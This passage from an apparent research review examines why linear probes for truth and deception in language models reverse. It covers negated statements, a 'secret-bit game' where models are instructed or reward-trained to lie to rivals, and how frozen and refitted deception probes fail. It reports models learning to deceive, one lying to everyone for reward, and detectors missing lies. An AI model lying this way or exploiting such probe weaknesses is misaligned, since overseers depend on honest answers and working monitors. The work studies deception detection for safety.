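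- On Mistral-7B and Phi-4, the score fell.
- On Qwen2.5-14B, it fell by 0.100 when the user asked again and rose by 0.117 when the user agreed.

The effect has good support on one model and some on another, but four others don't show it reliably. Wrong answers start with low scores, so their scores could drift upward by chance even on unseen questions, but the same drift produced no consistent rise in the other four models, whose probes also distinguished right first answers from wrong ones. The held-out analysis covers only answers that stayed wrong, so the larger rise for corrected answers has not been checked on unseen questions.

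On Qwen2.5-7B, answer identity can't explain the rise. Of the 81 wrong answers, 67 had the same text both times, and the scores of those 67 rose by 0.397 on average. The rise was also only weakly related to changes in the answer's likelihood. Tran measured the probability the model gave to "true" when asked to evaluate its answer, a measure very close to Lu's self-judgement. For the answers that stayed wrong, this probability rose by just 0.012. The probe therefore followed something other than the verdict the model gives when asked, which counts against the endorsement view.

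The distinction between a verdict and a commitment also appears in work on confidence. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026), models answered a question, rated their confidence, and later chose between giving that answer to a user and saying "I don't know". In Gemma 4 31B, a probe used the activation just after the answer, before the model had seen the prompt that offered this choice. The probe predicted the choice with an AUROC of about 0.94, but correctness with only about 0.66.

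Some of that gap is unsurprising, because the choice depends on the model's own computation while correctness depends on facts the model may not know. Kumaran also points out that if a model commits whenever its estimate of correctness passes some cut-off, the estimate will predict the choice better than correctness. Kumaran tested whether reported confidence contained anything else by removing the part predictable from the answer's probability. Across eight combinations of model and dataset, the remainder still predicted the later choice (median AUROC 0.64) but not correctness (0.49). In Gemma 4, adding a direction specific to reported confidence also changed how often the model committed, so the link isn't purely correlational.

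Kumaran found that the directions for commitment and correctness were roughly perpendicular in Gemma. If the same holds for self-judgement, the condition derived above implies that w(mixed) could reverse in Gemma but w(correctness) could not. Lu's reversals might then depend on the model or the task. Commitment may also be a different quantity from the verdict Lu asked for.

### Endorsement, fluency and familiarity

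A probe that reads answer identity gives "Lima" the same score wherever it appears. Researchers can therefore distinguish endorsement from answer identity by checking whether the score for "Lima" depends on whether the model endorses it. They would find it harder to distinguish endorsement from cues that might lead to it, such as how fluent or familiar the answer is.

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, argue for an interpretation based on familiarity. A model that has often seen "Barack Obama" near "Chicago" may correctly say that he studied in Chicago and wrongly say that he was born there, using the same association both times. They had two models complete 12,293 factual sentences, then blocked attention to the subject's name and measured how much the prediction changed. They classed an error as driven by association if the prediction changed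 more than it did on average for right answers.

In LLaMA-3-8B, existing detection methods had AUROCs of about 0.86 to 0.93 when separating right answers from errors not driven by association, but only 0.48 to 0.69 when the errors were driven by association. Cheang and colleagues conclude that the activations mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something.

This could also explain many of Lu's wrong endorsed answers. An actor strongly associated with a film may be both easy to recall and easy to endorse. Some of Lu's results limit this explanation. In one analysis, Lu fitted the directions only to differences between a right and a wrong answer to the same question, which cancels out the fame of the film. The correctness AUROCs still ranged from 0.148 to 0.443. But the subtraction doesn't remove differences in how strongly each actor is associated with the film.

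A better test would compare wrong answers the model endorses with wrong answers it rejects, matched for strength of association using Cheang and colleagues' measure. If the probe scores both groups alike, it reads familiarity. If it still scores the endorsed answers higher, familiarity alone doesn't explain the scores. Lu and Kumaran have already made a similar adjustment for fluency, using the answer's average log-probability, though this is a fairly crude measure.

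Rewording the input is another way to test this view. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) reports that truthfulness representations degrade under superficial changes to the input, even in models that usually answer correctly, and attributes this to reliance on resemblance to the training data. If a rewording lowers the probe's score while the model's verdict stays the same, the probe probably depends on familiarity. If the score and the verdict change together, the probe could be reading either familiarity or endorsement.

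Lu, Song and Wang (2025), in *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, report a dominant direction that encodes both what a model rates as good and which factual claims it accepts, so a probe that appears to read endorsement might be reading approval in general. On the other hand, *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) finds that a probe separating false claims that people of a given era believed from other false claims is nearly perpendicular to a truth probe, and argues that endorsement and truth are distinct signals. This is weak evidence about the model's own endorsement, because a role-played character's beliefs needn't be the model's, and perpendicular probes can still rank statements similarly.

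Some evidence suggests that probes can detect more than commitment. Kirin looked at answers that agreed with every other usable sampled answer to the same question. If agreement is a fair sign of commitment, the model was about equally committed to all of these answers. The probe still ranked right answers above wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.69, although this estimate is rough (interval 0.60 to 0.77) because only 36 of the 1,855 answers were wrong. Kirin also found that the probe added nothing measurable to a baseline that used agreement, features of the question, and the length, probability and uncertainty of the finished answers. The probe may have detected errors the model was committed to, but possibly through cues that are also available from the model's output.

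## Whether reversals vanish when the training data separate truth from the answer

When two labels agree on every training example, the natural remedy is to add examples where they disagree. If a reversal comes from the training data, a probe fitted to the larger set should again rank true statements above false ones. Researchers first tried this with negated statements, and more recently with models that lie.

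### Negation, the earlier case

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's classifier on LLaMA-30b and tested it on negated statements such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". About half of these statements were true, so guessing would score about 50%. The classifier labeled 81% to 83% of plain scientific statements correctly, depending on the layer, but only 37% to 41% of the negated ones. For statements about companies, negation lowered accuracy from 72–77% to 43–56%. Five of the six results on negated statements were below chance.

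Levinstein and Herrmann then trained new classifiers on more data, including the plain versions of the test statements and negated statements on the other topic. Accuracy on the negated test statements was still only 53% to 63%. They conclude that the original classifiers had probably learned some feature that correlates with truth in the training data but not in general. A simpler explanation for the weak improvement may be that the new training data contained few negations. For the test on negated facts, they added 550 negated statements to about 16,000 others, or about 3% of the total.

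Marks and Tegmark explain how the word "not" can reverse a score. "Agadir is in Morocco" and "Agadir is not in Morocco" both contain closely associated names, but only the first is true. If a model represents how closely the names are associated, that feature correlates positively with truth among plain statements and negatively among negated ones. The correlation between truth and the likelihood of the text also changes sign. In LLaMA-2-70B, it is 0.85 for plain statements about cities and −0.63 for negated ones.

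If the association feature dominates, the direction from false to true statements reverses when the statements are negated. The direction stays the same if a feature for truth itself dominates, and becomes roughly perpendicular if both are strong. Marks and Tegmark saw all three patterns in LLaMA-2-13B, with opposite directions in the early layers, then perpendicular directions, and finally the same direction. For statements of the form "x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y", the directions were opposite in the 13B model but the same in the 70B model.

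Marks and Tegmark predicted that training on statements together with their opposites would improve transfer, and it did. For statements about cities, most of the gain was on other negated statements. But adding "smaller than" statements to "larger than" statements also helped on datasets unrelated to comparing numbers.

### Two directions for truth

In *Truth is Universal*, Bürger and colleagues turn this account into a formula. In slightly simplified notation, they approximate the activation of a statement as

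h ≈ m + τ·g + τ·p·q

Here m is the average for the topic, τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The vector g is a general truth direction, and q is a truth direction whose sign depends on negation.

| Statement | τ | p | τ·p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agadir is in Morocco | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Agadir is in Chile | −1 | +1 | −1 |
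| Agadir is not in Morocco | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| Agadir is not in Chile | +1 | −1 | −1 |

The product τ·p is +1 whenever the sentence would be true without the "not", so q could easily be Marks and Tegmark's association feature. Among affirmative statements, τ and τ·p are identical. A difference-of-means probe fitted to them therefore has weights along g + q. Among negated statements, true and false differ along g − q, so the average gap in the probe's scores is proportional to

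(g + q) · (g − q) = |g|² − |q|²

The probe reverses if q is longer than g. If the training data contain equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements, q cancels and the probe's weights lie along g alone.

Bürger and colleagues fitted both directions to LLaMA3-8B and tested them on topics left out of the fitting. The AUROC along g was close to 1 for both affirmative and negated statements. The AUROC along q was close to 1 for affirmative statements but close to 0 for negated ones. So the model's activations contain one signal that reverses for negated statements and one that doesn't, and a probe fitted only to affirmative statements mixes them.

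They also built a lie detector from g and a second direction that distinguishes affirmative from negated statements. On responses to 26 role-play scenarios, each with and without an incentive to lie, the detector was right 94% of the time, compared with 79% for ordinary logistic regression trained on the same balanced data. Balancing alone therefore did not give the best result. The test was small and left out ambiguous responses, using only the 104 of 208 that were clearly truthful or clearly lies.

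Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Probing the Geometry of Truth* that failures on negated statements depend more on the model than on the probe. They fitted four kinds of probe to affirmative statements on each of six topics, then tested them on the negated statements for that topic. If an AUROC above 0.5 counts as success, the probes failed on all six topics in Llama-2-7B. They succeeded on four in Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, five in Llama-3.1-70B, and all six in its instruction-tuned version.

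This is a weak requirement, since under the formula the two truth directions need only be less than 90° apart. Bao and colleagues didn't measure the angle, but their results suggest that g is larger relative to q in more capable models, which matches what Marks and Tegmark saw as models got larger. All the models come from one family, so this may not hold in other families.

Adding negated statements to the training data also rules out only one of the properties a probe might detect instead of truth. In a shorter account of their work, *Still no Lie Detector for LLMs*, Levinstein and Herrmann list others, such as "true and commonly believed" and "true and easy to verify online". Researchers can reliably label only statements whose truth they know, and most of those are also commonly believed or easy to verify. Some of these alternatives will therefore remain unless researchers accept less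 reliable labels.

*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, a later paper co-written by Lennart Bürger, tested eight published probes on 8,916 responses from models role-playing people with false beliefs. Many failed, particularly when the right and wrong answers followed the same persona prompt. The paper calls for training data that separate truth from the concepts that usually accompany it.

### The secret-bit game

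In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Dylan Jayabahu applies this remedy to lying. The system prompt gives the model a secret bit, 0 or 1. A user who claims to be an ally or a rival then asks for its value. The model is supposed to tell allies the true value and rivals the opposite.

The model answers with a single letter, using a code given in the prompt, such as L for 0 and K for 1. The letters and their meanings change at random from trial to trial, so a letter carries no information about the secret bit without the code. The table shows the labels for two trials with this code and a secret bit of 1, whose prompts differ only in whether they say "ally" or "rival".

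| Label | Ally trial | Rival trial |
|---|---|---|
| Truth value (the secret bit) | 1 | 1 |
| Prescribed answer | 1 | 0 |
| Prescribed letter | K | L |
| Answer given | depends on the model | depends on the model |

Truth value and prescribed answer have the same labels on ally trials, so fitting a probe for either one on the same activations gives the same probe. Jayabahu calls this complete agreement between labels "perfect aliasing". Testing on new ally trials can't show what the probe measures, because the labels agree there too. Affirmative statements have the same problem, since τ and τ·p agree on all of them.

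The random codes remove one possible confound, because the letter no longer correlates with the truth value. They can't separate the truth value from the prescribed answer on ally trials, because there the two agree in meaning and not just in wording. Only rival trials can separate them, since on those trials a probe that follows the prescribed answer should have a truth AUROC near 0, by the complement rule.

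### Fitting on allies or on both

Jayabahu made models lie in two ways, by instructing some to deceive rivals and by training others with rewards. The first version of the rewards gave +1 for telling an ally the truth, −1 for lying to an ally, +1.5 for lying to a rival and −2 for telling a rival the truth. With these rewards, Gemma-2-9B learned to lie to every rival while telling allies the truth at least 99.8% of the time.

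The other models had more trouble learning the intended rule. Qwen2.5-14B ended up lying to everyone, which still earns 0.25 points per trial on average. It learned the rule only after Jayabahu changed the rewards to +1 for the intended answer and −2 for any other. Under the original settings, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B learned to tell allies the truth but gave every rival the same answer, whatever the secret bit was.

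For each model, Jayabahu fitted one logistic regression to ally trials and another to ally and rival trials together, both with the true bit as the label. The probes use the activation just before the model outputs its letter. The table shows their truth AUROC at the final layer on about 150 held-out rival trials. The Gemma-2-9B value in the first row is an average over three training runs.

| Model | Source of the lying | False answers to rivals | Fitted on allies | Fitted on both |
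|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | reward | 100% | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | reward, larger training steps and batches | 100% | 0.056 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | reward, corrected | 99.6% | 0.023 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | instruction | 93.7% | 0.019 | 1.000 |
| Gemma-2-9B | instruction | 79.7% | 0.015 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | reward, same answer to all rivals | 46.5% | 0.815 | 1.000 |
| Mistral-7B | reward, same answer to all rivals | 53.5% | 0.969 | 1.000 |

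A new probe trained on the mixed data scores 1.000 on the same activations where the original probe still scores 0.006. The original probe's reversal is real, but it does not show that Gemma had lost or erased the truth, since a linear probe can still recover it perfectly from the activations.

The comparison also doesn't show that other reversals have this cause. Jayabahu doesn't reproduce or dispute Taufeeque and colleagues' below-chance result after reinforcement learning, and the labels in that work aren't necessarily exact opposites.

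The old and new probes point in different directions, at an angle of roughly 55°. The cosine between their weights at the final layer was between 0.53 and 0.59 in the four reward-trained models Jayabahu compared. It would have been −1 if the new probe were just the old one with its sign flipped, which would also score close to 1 on rival trials. However, Jayabahu didn't keep the held-out scores on ally trials, so the results don't show directly that one probe ranks both kinds of trial correctly.

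The reversal also depends on the layer. In one of the Gemma runs, the ally-fitted probe still worked at layer 16, fell to 0.354 at layer 26, and stayed at 0.000 from layer 29 through the last layer, 42. This resembles Mallen and Belrose's finding that probes on later layers depended more on the name in the prompt. An ally-fitted probe from an earlier layer of this model recovers the bit perfectly, so labeled lies aren't needed to recover it. But a researcher without labeled lies wouldn't know which layer to trust.

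### Which answer the reversed probe follows

A model that lies to every rival always gives them the prescribed answer, so the first rows of the table can't show whether a probe follows the prescribed answer or the answer given. Instructed Gemma offers a partial test, because it lies to rivals only 79.7% of the time. If the secret bits are balanced, a score that records the answer given should have a truth AUROC of about 1 − 0.797, or 0.20. The actual value is 0.015, much closer to the 0 expected from a probe that follows the prescribed answer.

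A probe might also track how strongly the model leans toward an answer. In the steering runs described below, instructed Gemma never told a rival the truth when the bit was 0, but did so 42% of the time when the bit was 1. It therefore answered 1 every time the bit was 0 and 42% of the time when the bit was 1. If it leaned more strongly toward 1 when the bit was 0, a graded score could rank nearly every pair backward even though many of the answers were the same. Jayabahu's reported results don't include the comparison needed to decide between these explanations.

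In the two models that always gave rivals the same answer, a probe for the prescribed answer should still have reversed, because that answer is the opposite of the truth. A probe that followed only the answer given should have scored about 0.5, because that answer doesn't vary. The ally-fitted probes scored 0.815 and 0.969, which suggests that they contained some signal for the truth.

A probe that mixes the answer with the truth could explain both sets of results, much as one that mixes the answer with correctness could reverse on No questions. Suppose its score is u·A + v·T, where A is the answer given and T is the truth value. If the model lies to every rival, the score reverses when u exceeds v. If the model gives every rival the same answer, the first term is constant and the score ranks the bits correctly for any positive v. A probe with u > v > 0 would therefore reverse in the lying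 models and rank the bits correctly in the constant-answer ones.

This is only a possible explanation, since the models differ in their training and each has its own probe. The two Llama models in the table started from the same base model and differed only in the size of the training steps and batches. But in another reward-trained Llama run that behaved the same way as the constant-answer one, the ally-fitted probe scored 0.881, compared with 0.815 in the constant-answer run. The records contain no explanation for the difference.

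In three other reward-training runs with Llama-3.1-8B, the ally-fitted probe's final-layer AUROC did not fall steadily as lying became more common. It stayed at 1.000 until the model was lying to at least 90% of rivals, then fell to nearly 0 over a few checkpoints. If the probe had tracked only the model's answer, its AUROC would have fallen much earlier. Throughout these runs, an ally-fitted probe from a middle layer still predicted the true bit correctly on 86% to 100% of rival trials.

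### More examples and labeled lies

The mixed probe had about 700 training examples and the ally-fitted probe had about 350. Jayabahu didn't compare them at equal size, so some of the improvement could come from the extra data. But having too few examples usually makes a probe noisier, which pulls its AUROC toward 0.5, so it probably doesn't explain an almost perfect reversal. In the models that reversed, the ally-fitted probes also reached an AUROC of 1.000 at earlier layers with the same number of examples. Fitting a mixed probe to 350 examples would have been a simple way to settle this.

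The labeled rival trials are a bigger limitation. Jayabahu trained and tested the mixed probe on the same kind of lies, a much easier test than Levinstein and Herrmann's, who trained on negated statements about one topic and tested on another. The perfect score shows that the bit is recoverable, but not how to build a detector for a model that nobody has caught lying, because there would be no labeled lies to train on.

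The secret bit was also written in the prompt. The mixed probe could read it from Gemma by layer 4, and may have found only a copy of the bit from the prompt that was still present at the last layer. The model must invert the bit to answer a rival, so it would be surprising if it had no usable record of it. The result would be more informative if the model had to work out the truth itself.

### When the model has to infer the bit

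Jayabahu therefore tried a version of the game in which the prompt gives two quantities and a rule. For example, queue P holds 74 items, queue Q holds 21, and the bit is 1 if P holds fewer than Q, so here the bit is 0. The difficulty lies in both comparing the numbers and reading the rule, because some prompts use "fewer" and others use "more".

The bit is an exclusive-or of which quantity is larger and which rule applies, so a linear probe can't compute it just by adding signals for the two. This partly answers the objection to Sun and colleagues' addition problems that a probe might have done some of the arithmetic itself.

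When Gemma-2-9B was instructed to deceive rivals, separate probes decoded both ingredients perfectly at layers 8 and 16. A mixed probe for the bit was near chance at those layers, at 0.442 and 0.530, but reached 1.000 by layer 24. So the probe couldn't construct the bit from the ingredients at the earlier layers, and the model seems to have combined them between layers 16 and 24. More complicated features could still have helped the probe, but it probably wasn't copying anything from the prompt.

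The rest of the original result appeared only in part. The ally-fitted probe's truth AUROC in Gemma was between 0.374 and 0.551 across the layers Jayabahu measured, and the model lied to only 54.5% of rivals. In instructed Qwen2.5-14B, which lied to 63.9% of rivals, the ally-fitted probe scored 0.285 at layer 40 and 0.352 at the last layer, while the mixed probe scored 1.000 at both. With balanced bits, a score that depended only on the answer given would have an AUROC of about 0.46 in Gemma and 0.36 in Qwen. These mild reversals are roughly what a probe that reads the answer would produce, though scores this close to chance could have other causes.

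The models also weren't very good at the task. Gemma answered allies correctly 73.3% of the time and Qwen 86.3%. In two runs with Llama-3.1-8B, the mixed probe reached only 0.872 and 0.958, and the model answered allies correctly about half the time, no better than guessing. Jayabahu tried and failed three times to train a model by reward to tell allies the truth and lie to rivals about an inferred bit. No model has yet both lied reliably about an inferred bit and shown a nearly perfect reversal of the ally-fitted probe.

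Jayabahu also fitted a mixed probe to two kinds of prompt and applied it unchanged to two other kinds with different subjects and wording. Its AUROC was 0.984 at layer 28 and 0.931 at the last layer. This transfer is encouraging, but the new prompts still required comparing two quantities.

In a variation on this test, Jayabahu produced a reversal on purpose. All the training prompts used the "more" rule, so the bit was always 1 when the first quantity was larger. When the frozen probe was tested on prompts with the opposite rule, its AUROC fell to 0.000 at layers 16 and 20. With both rules in the training data, the reversal disappeared, and the probe scored near chance at layer 16 and well above chance by layer 20. This is perhaps the clearest case in which separating the labels removed a reversal, since the model and its reason for lying stayed the same. The single-rule probe recovered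 to an AUROC of 0.939 at layer 28, so even a badly confounded training set doesn't produce a reversal at every layer.

A mixed probe can also reverse. Jayabahu fitted one to Gemma on the original game, where the prompt states the bit, and applied it unchanged to the game with inferred bits. In the reward-trained model its AUROC fell as low as 0.282, although a probe fitted to the new game scored 1.000. The direction that looked like truth in the original game was therefore at least partly specific to that game, whose data separated truth from the prescribed answer but not from everything else that might change.

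### Readable is not the same as used

A probe shows that the bit can be extracted from an activation, but not that the rest of the model extracts it. Each layer adds to the activation, so a copy of the bit can remain there long after the model last uses it. Gemma must use the bit somewhere, because it couldn't lie to every rival without a value to invert. But it may not use the direction that a probe finds at layer 32.

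Jayabahu tested this by steering, which means adding a probe's direction to the model's activations and checking how its answers change. In the reward-trained Gemma that lied to every rival, adding or subtracting the mixed probe's direction produced at most 2 truthful answers out of 1,000. The largest vector used was 1.35 times as long as a typical activation at that layer.

Instructed Gemma sometimes told rivals the truth, so its answers had more room to change in either direction. When the bit was 1, it told the truth 42% of the time without steering. This rate ranged from 37% to 52% when steered along the mixed probe's direction, and from 16% to 93% along the ally-fitted probe's direction, so the probe that read the truth better had less influence on the answer. When the bit was 0, the model almost always lied, whichever direction Jayabahu used.

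Marks and Tegmark had already seen a version of this. Adding "smaller than" statements to the training data made their probes more accurate on Spanish translations. But in LLaMA-2-13B, steering with the resulting difference-of-means direction closed only 26% of the gap between the model's responses to false and true statements, compared with 71% for the direction fitted to "larger than" statements alone. For statements about cities, training on opposites improved both the probe and the steering, so a more accurate probe doesn't always steer the model less effectively.

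In Gemma, pushing toward "the bit is 1" made the model answer 1 to rivals more often. If the push had changed the model's record of the bit before the model inverted it for a rival, one would expect it to answer 0 more often. This makes it more likely that the push acted on the answer itself. The result isn't conclusive, because the model could use a truth signal in other ways, and Jayabahu cautions that applying the same push on every trial can't distinguish a representation of truth that the model uses from a general bias toward one answer.

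The probes' effects on the answers also depended on the layer. At layers 8 and 16, where the two probes' directions were almost identical, their effects were similar. At layers 24 and 32, the directions differed more, and the ally-fitted one generally had the stronger effect. At layer 40, they differed even more, but neither had much effect, possibly because only two layers remained after it.

When Jayabahu removed the mixed probe's direction, the model's behavior didn't change. This doesn't show that the model ignores the bit, because a new probe could still read it perfectly from what remained. Removing up to eight directions didn't fully hide the bit either. Replacing the entire activation with one from an ally trial did change the answers, but it also replaced the information about who was asking and which answer to give.

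## Whether the reversal belongs to the model or to the fitted probe

A probe's AUROC depends on both the activations and the probe's weights. Many researchers fit a new probe for each prompt, training checkpoint or model they compare. If the AUROC is then 0.9 in one condition and 0.1 in another, the activations may have changed, the probe's weights may have changed, or both.

### What refitting mixes together

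Fitting a probe under each of two prompts gives four combinations of probe and prompt to test. A refitted comparison uses only the two in which each probe is tested under the prompt it was fitted on. A frozen comparison applies one probe under both prompts, so any difference must come from the activations.

A made-up example based on the secret-bit game shows how much this can matter. Suppose the activations contain a signal of strength a for the true bit and a perpendicular signal of strength b for the prescribed answer. The two signals agree on ally trials, so a difference-of-means probe fitted to those trials has weights (a, b). On rival trials the answer signal changes sign, so a probe with weights (w₁, w₂) separates the two bit values by an amount proportional to w₁a − w₂b.

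Suppose the strengths (a, b) are (1.1, 1.0) under prompt 1 and (1.0, 1.05) under prompt 2. The table gives the separation on rival trials, and a negative number means a reversal.

| Rival trials under | Probe fitted under prompt 1 | Probe fitted under prompt 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 0.21 | 0.05 |
| Prompt 2 | 0.05 | −0.10 |

With little noise, the AUROC is close to 0 in the bottom right cell and close to 1 in the other three. A researcher who refits the probe sees only the top left and bottom right cells, and finds a complete reversal. Yet the old probe still works on the new activations, and the new probe on the old ones. The truth signal lost only about a tenth of its strength. Both probes rank every ally trial correctly, so testing them on truthful data wouldn't reveal the problem.

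*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) uses a similar method to find why a probe fails on a new dataset whose best layer is different. It tests the original probe at its own layer, the same weights at the new layer, and a probe retrained on the original data at the new layer. If only the retrained probe works, the failure came from the choice of layer and not from the training data.

### Fifteen ways to tell a model to lie

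In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu tested refitting directly, using 15 versions of the instruction to deceive rivals. The mildest asks Llama-3.1-8B to consider whether revealing the value is wise, and the strongest orders it to lie on every rival request without exception. The model's weights stayed the same. The model answered with the bit itself, not a coded letter, and the probes read the final layer.

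When Jayabahu fitted a new probe to the ally trials under each version, the truth AUROC on rival trials ranged from 0.080 to 1.000. A single probe, fitted under a standard instruction to report the opposite value and then frozen, never reversed on the other 14 versions, scoring between 0.875 and 1.000.

The largest gap came under the strongest instruction, where the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the frozen one 0.986 on the same rival trials. Both probes had correctly labeled every held-out ally trial under that instruction. The two probes were given identical activations, so the whole gap comes from their weights.

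Differences in how often the model lied don't explain the spread either. In twelve pairs of instructions, the two lying rates were within five percentage points of each other, but the refitted probes' AUROCs differed by a median of 0.335. The frozen probe's scores, available for ten of the pairs, differed by a median of 0.025. In one pair, the model lied to 80.3% of rivals under one instruction and 80.5% under the other, but the refitted probes scored 0.998 and 0.080.

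The activations did change with the instruction, though. Jayabahu ran the same 400 games under each version and measured how far the activations moved from those under the standard instruction. From layer 16 on, they moved further on rival trials than on ally trials for all 14 versions. At the final layer, the average shift was 36% of the activation's length on rival trials and 24% on ally trials. The frozen probe's ranking mostly stayed the same despite these shifts, but we can't tell from a refitted probe how much of the change in the probe came from them.

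The choice of probe to freeze probably matters a lot. The frozen probe came from the standard instruction and already ranked its own rival trials almost perfectly (0.998). If Jayabahu had instead frozen the probe from the strongest instruction, it might have reversed under many of the versions, which would have led to a quite different conclusion, but nobody has tried this. The frozen probe was also an imperfect truth detector, as its accuracy on ally trials fell to 79% under one version.

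Repeating a single condition can change whether the probe appears to reverse. In three runs of the game with instructed Qwen2.5-7B, the ally-fitted probe scored 0.205, 0.479 and 0.531, and only the first run would have been reported as a reversal. These models had no reward training that could make them differ, so the variation presumably comes from which trials each run included.

### When the frozen probe is the one that misleads

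A frozen probe may fail because its fitted direction doesn't suit the new task. This happened when Jayabahu moved a probe from stated to inferred bits. The frozen probe fell to 0.282, while a refitted one reached 1.000. The reward-trained Gemma model lied to only 23.5% of rivals in the new game, so reliable lying can't explain the reversal.

The refitted score shows that a linear probe can still recover the bit, but the frozen score shows that the old direction no longer does. The scores come from different sets of trials, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap. A researcher with only the frozen score might think that the truth had been inverted, or with only the refitted score, that nothing had changed.

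A frozen probe can also lose accuracy while still ranking examples well. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) studies when reward training teaches a model to bluff. It uses a probe for whether a problem's answer can be derived rather than for truth, but the measurement problem is the same. In ten runs that the paper classes as collapsed, the frozen probe gave derivable problems average scores of +22 to +27 and underivable ones +2 to +13. A positive score counts as "derivable", so even the average score for underivable problems was on the wrong side of the cut-off. The AUROC was still between 0.92 and 0.99, so training had shifted the scores but left their order mostly intact.

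Refitting a probe can make a signal look stronger as well as reversed. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) fitted probes to five models before and after fine-tuning them on wrong answers. The best AUROC before fine-tuning ranged from 0.725 to 0.838, and fine-tuning raised it by 0.162 to 0.275. The paper rightly cautions that this doesn't prove a representation of honesty became stronger, because fine-tuning may have left other traces in the activations. A sensible next step would be to apply the original probes to the fine-tuned models. If their AUROC also rose, fine-tuning probably strengthened something that was already there.

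### Models trained to lie and models told to lie

Jayabahu at first seemed to find that reward training and instructions affect a model differently. On Llama-3.1-8B, the ally-fitted probe scored 0.000 on rival trials after reward training, but 0.985 to 0.998 in three runs with an instructed model. These scores alone don't establish that training a model to lie reverses its representation of truth while telling it to lie doesn't.

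But the reward-trained model lied to every rival, while the instructed one lied to only 73.5% of them and gave allies the right answer 90.2% of the time. The two models therefore differ in how reliably they lie as well as in what makes them lie, and the comparison can't separate these effects. Reliable behavior and reversal tend to go together in these experiments. In every recorded setup where a model told at least 98% of allies the truth and lied to at least 99% of rivals, the final-layer score was 0.056 or lower.

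How often a model lies to rivals isn't enough to predict a reversal. An instructed Mistral-7B lied to every rival, but its probe scored 0.970. The model also told allies the truth only 53% of the time, so its answers were poor predictors of the truth labels in the training data. The probe may therefore have learned to rely little on those answers.

To match behavior, Jayabahu compared eight pairs of models, each with one reward-trained and one instructed model, that all lied to every rival and told every ally the truth. Three pairs used Gemma-2-9B, three used Qwen2.5-14B and two used Qwen2.5-32B. Both models scored 0.000 in every pair, so the gap seen in Llama did not appear.

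Another apparent difference between trained and instructed lying disappeared in the matched models. In the original Llama comparison, replacing a rival trial's mid-layer activation with one from an ally trial flipped the reward-trained model's answer at least 99% of the time, but the instructed model's answer only 50.5% to 61% of the time. In the matched Gemma and 14B Qwen models, the swap flipped at least 95.5% of answers for both kinds of lying.

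This result fails to reproduce the gap, which is weaker than evidence that the two kinds of lying are the same. Llama had no matched pair, so the original difference might still be real in that model. AUROC also can't fall below 0, so two models can tie at 0.000 even if their classes are separated by different amounts. If scores are normally distributed and the class averages are five standard deviations apart in the wrong order, the AUROC is about 0.0002. If they are ten apart, it is smaller still, but both round to 0.000. Each model also had its own fitted probe, and equal AUROCs don't imply equal directions.

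To argue for equality, a researcher has to choose the largest difference that would count as negligible, then show that the data exclude anything larger. Jayabahu ran this test with a margin of 0.05 on two measures that weren't stuck at an extreme. The models' uncertainty between the two possible answers passed, but a measure of the probe's direction didn't, because its 90% interval ran from −0.009 to 0.051, just past the margin.

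The matched models also differed three tokens before the answer, where the AUROC was higher in the reward-trained model in all eight pairs, by 0.12 on average (95% interval 0.04 to 0.20). The reward-trained models were therefore less reversed there, which is the opposite of what one would expect if reward training taught them to hide the truth.

### The prompts used to fit the probe

A below-chance result outside the secret-bit game also depends on how the probe was fitted. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, trained probes on Gemma-2-9B to tell honest instructions from deceptive ones. They inserted the same factual statement, without its last five tokens, as the model's response to both instructions, so that a probe couldn't succeed by checking whether the statement was true. They then tested the probes on ten datasets of the model's own responses.

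The MASK known facts dataset pressures the model to lie about facts it knows. A probe fitted with a standard pair of prompts, which told the model to pretend to be an honest or a deceptive person, scored 0.374 on this dataset. A probe fitted with a different pair, which told the model either to state the truth even when inconvenient or to give the more convenient answer, scored 0.697 on the same responses. The model and layer were also the same, so this reversal depended on the prompts used for fitting.

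Natarajan and colleagues chose the better pair after seeing the results, which could have inflated its score. When they repeated the choice ten times using a random half of the data, they got the same pair nine times, so luck probably isn't the main explanation. But 0.697 is still a mediocre score. Probes trained directly on each dataset reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets.

One proposed explanation for the reversal is that the standard probe treats an honest answer as deceptive when the role calls for a lie, which would make it a probe for something close to the prescribed answer. In one example, the prompt casts the model as a Boeing spokesperson who should protect the company, and an airline executive asks whether Boeing knew about software problems before two crashes. The standard probe flagged a truthful answer as deceptive, while a probe fitted with prompts about outright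 lies did not. The explanation is plausible, but it comes from reading individual responses and nobody has tested it separately.

Natarajan and colleagues trained about 2,000 probes with different prompt pairs, facts, layers and token selections to see which of these choices mattered most. They scored every probe on the same held-out responses from three datasets, which didn't include MASK. The table shows how much of the variance in AUROC each choice accounted for.

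| Choice | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt pair | 70.6% | 71.0% |
| Layer | 2.7% | 5.8% |
| Facts used for training | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| Token selection | 0.6% | 0.3% |

The test responses stayed the same, so the 70.6% comes from differences between the probes. Many published differences between deception probes could have the same source.

The small share for layers is less informative, because the Gemma probes used only layers 20, 25 and 31. In the secret-bit game, reversals in Gemma depended heavily on the layer. The facts could hardly have had much effect either, because the same facts follow both prompts and their effects mostly cancel.

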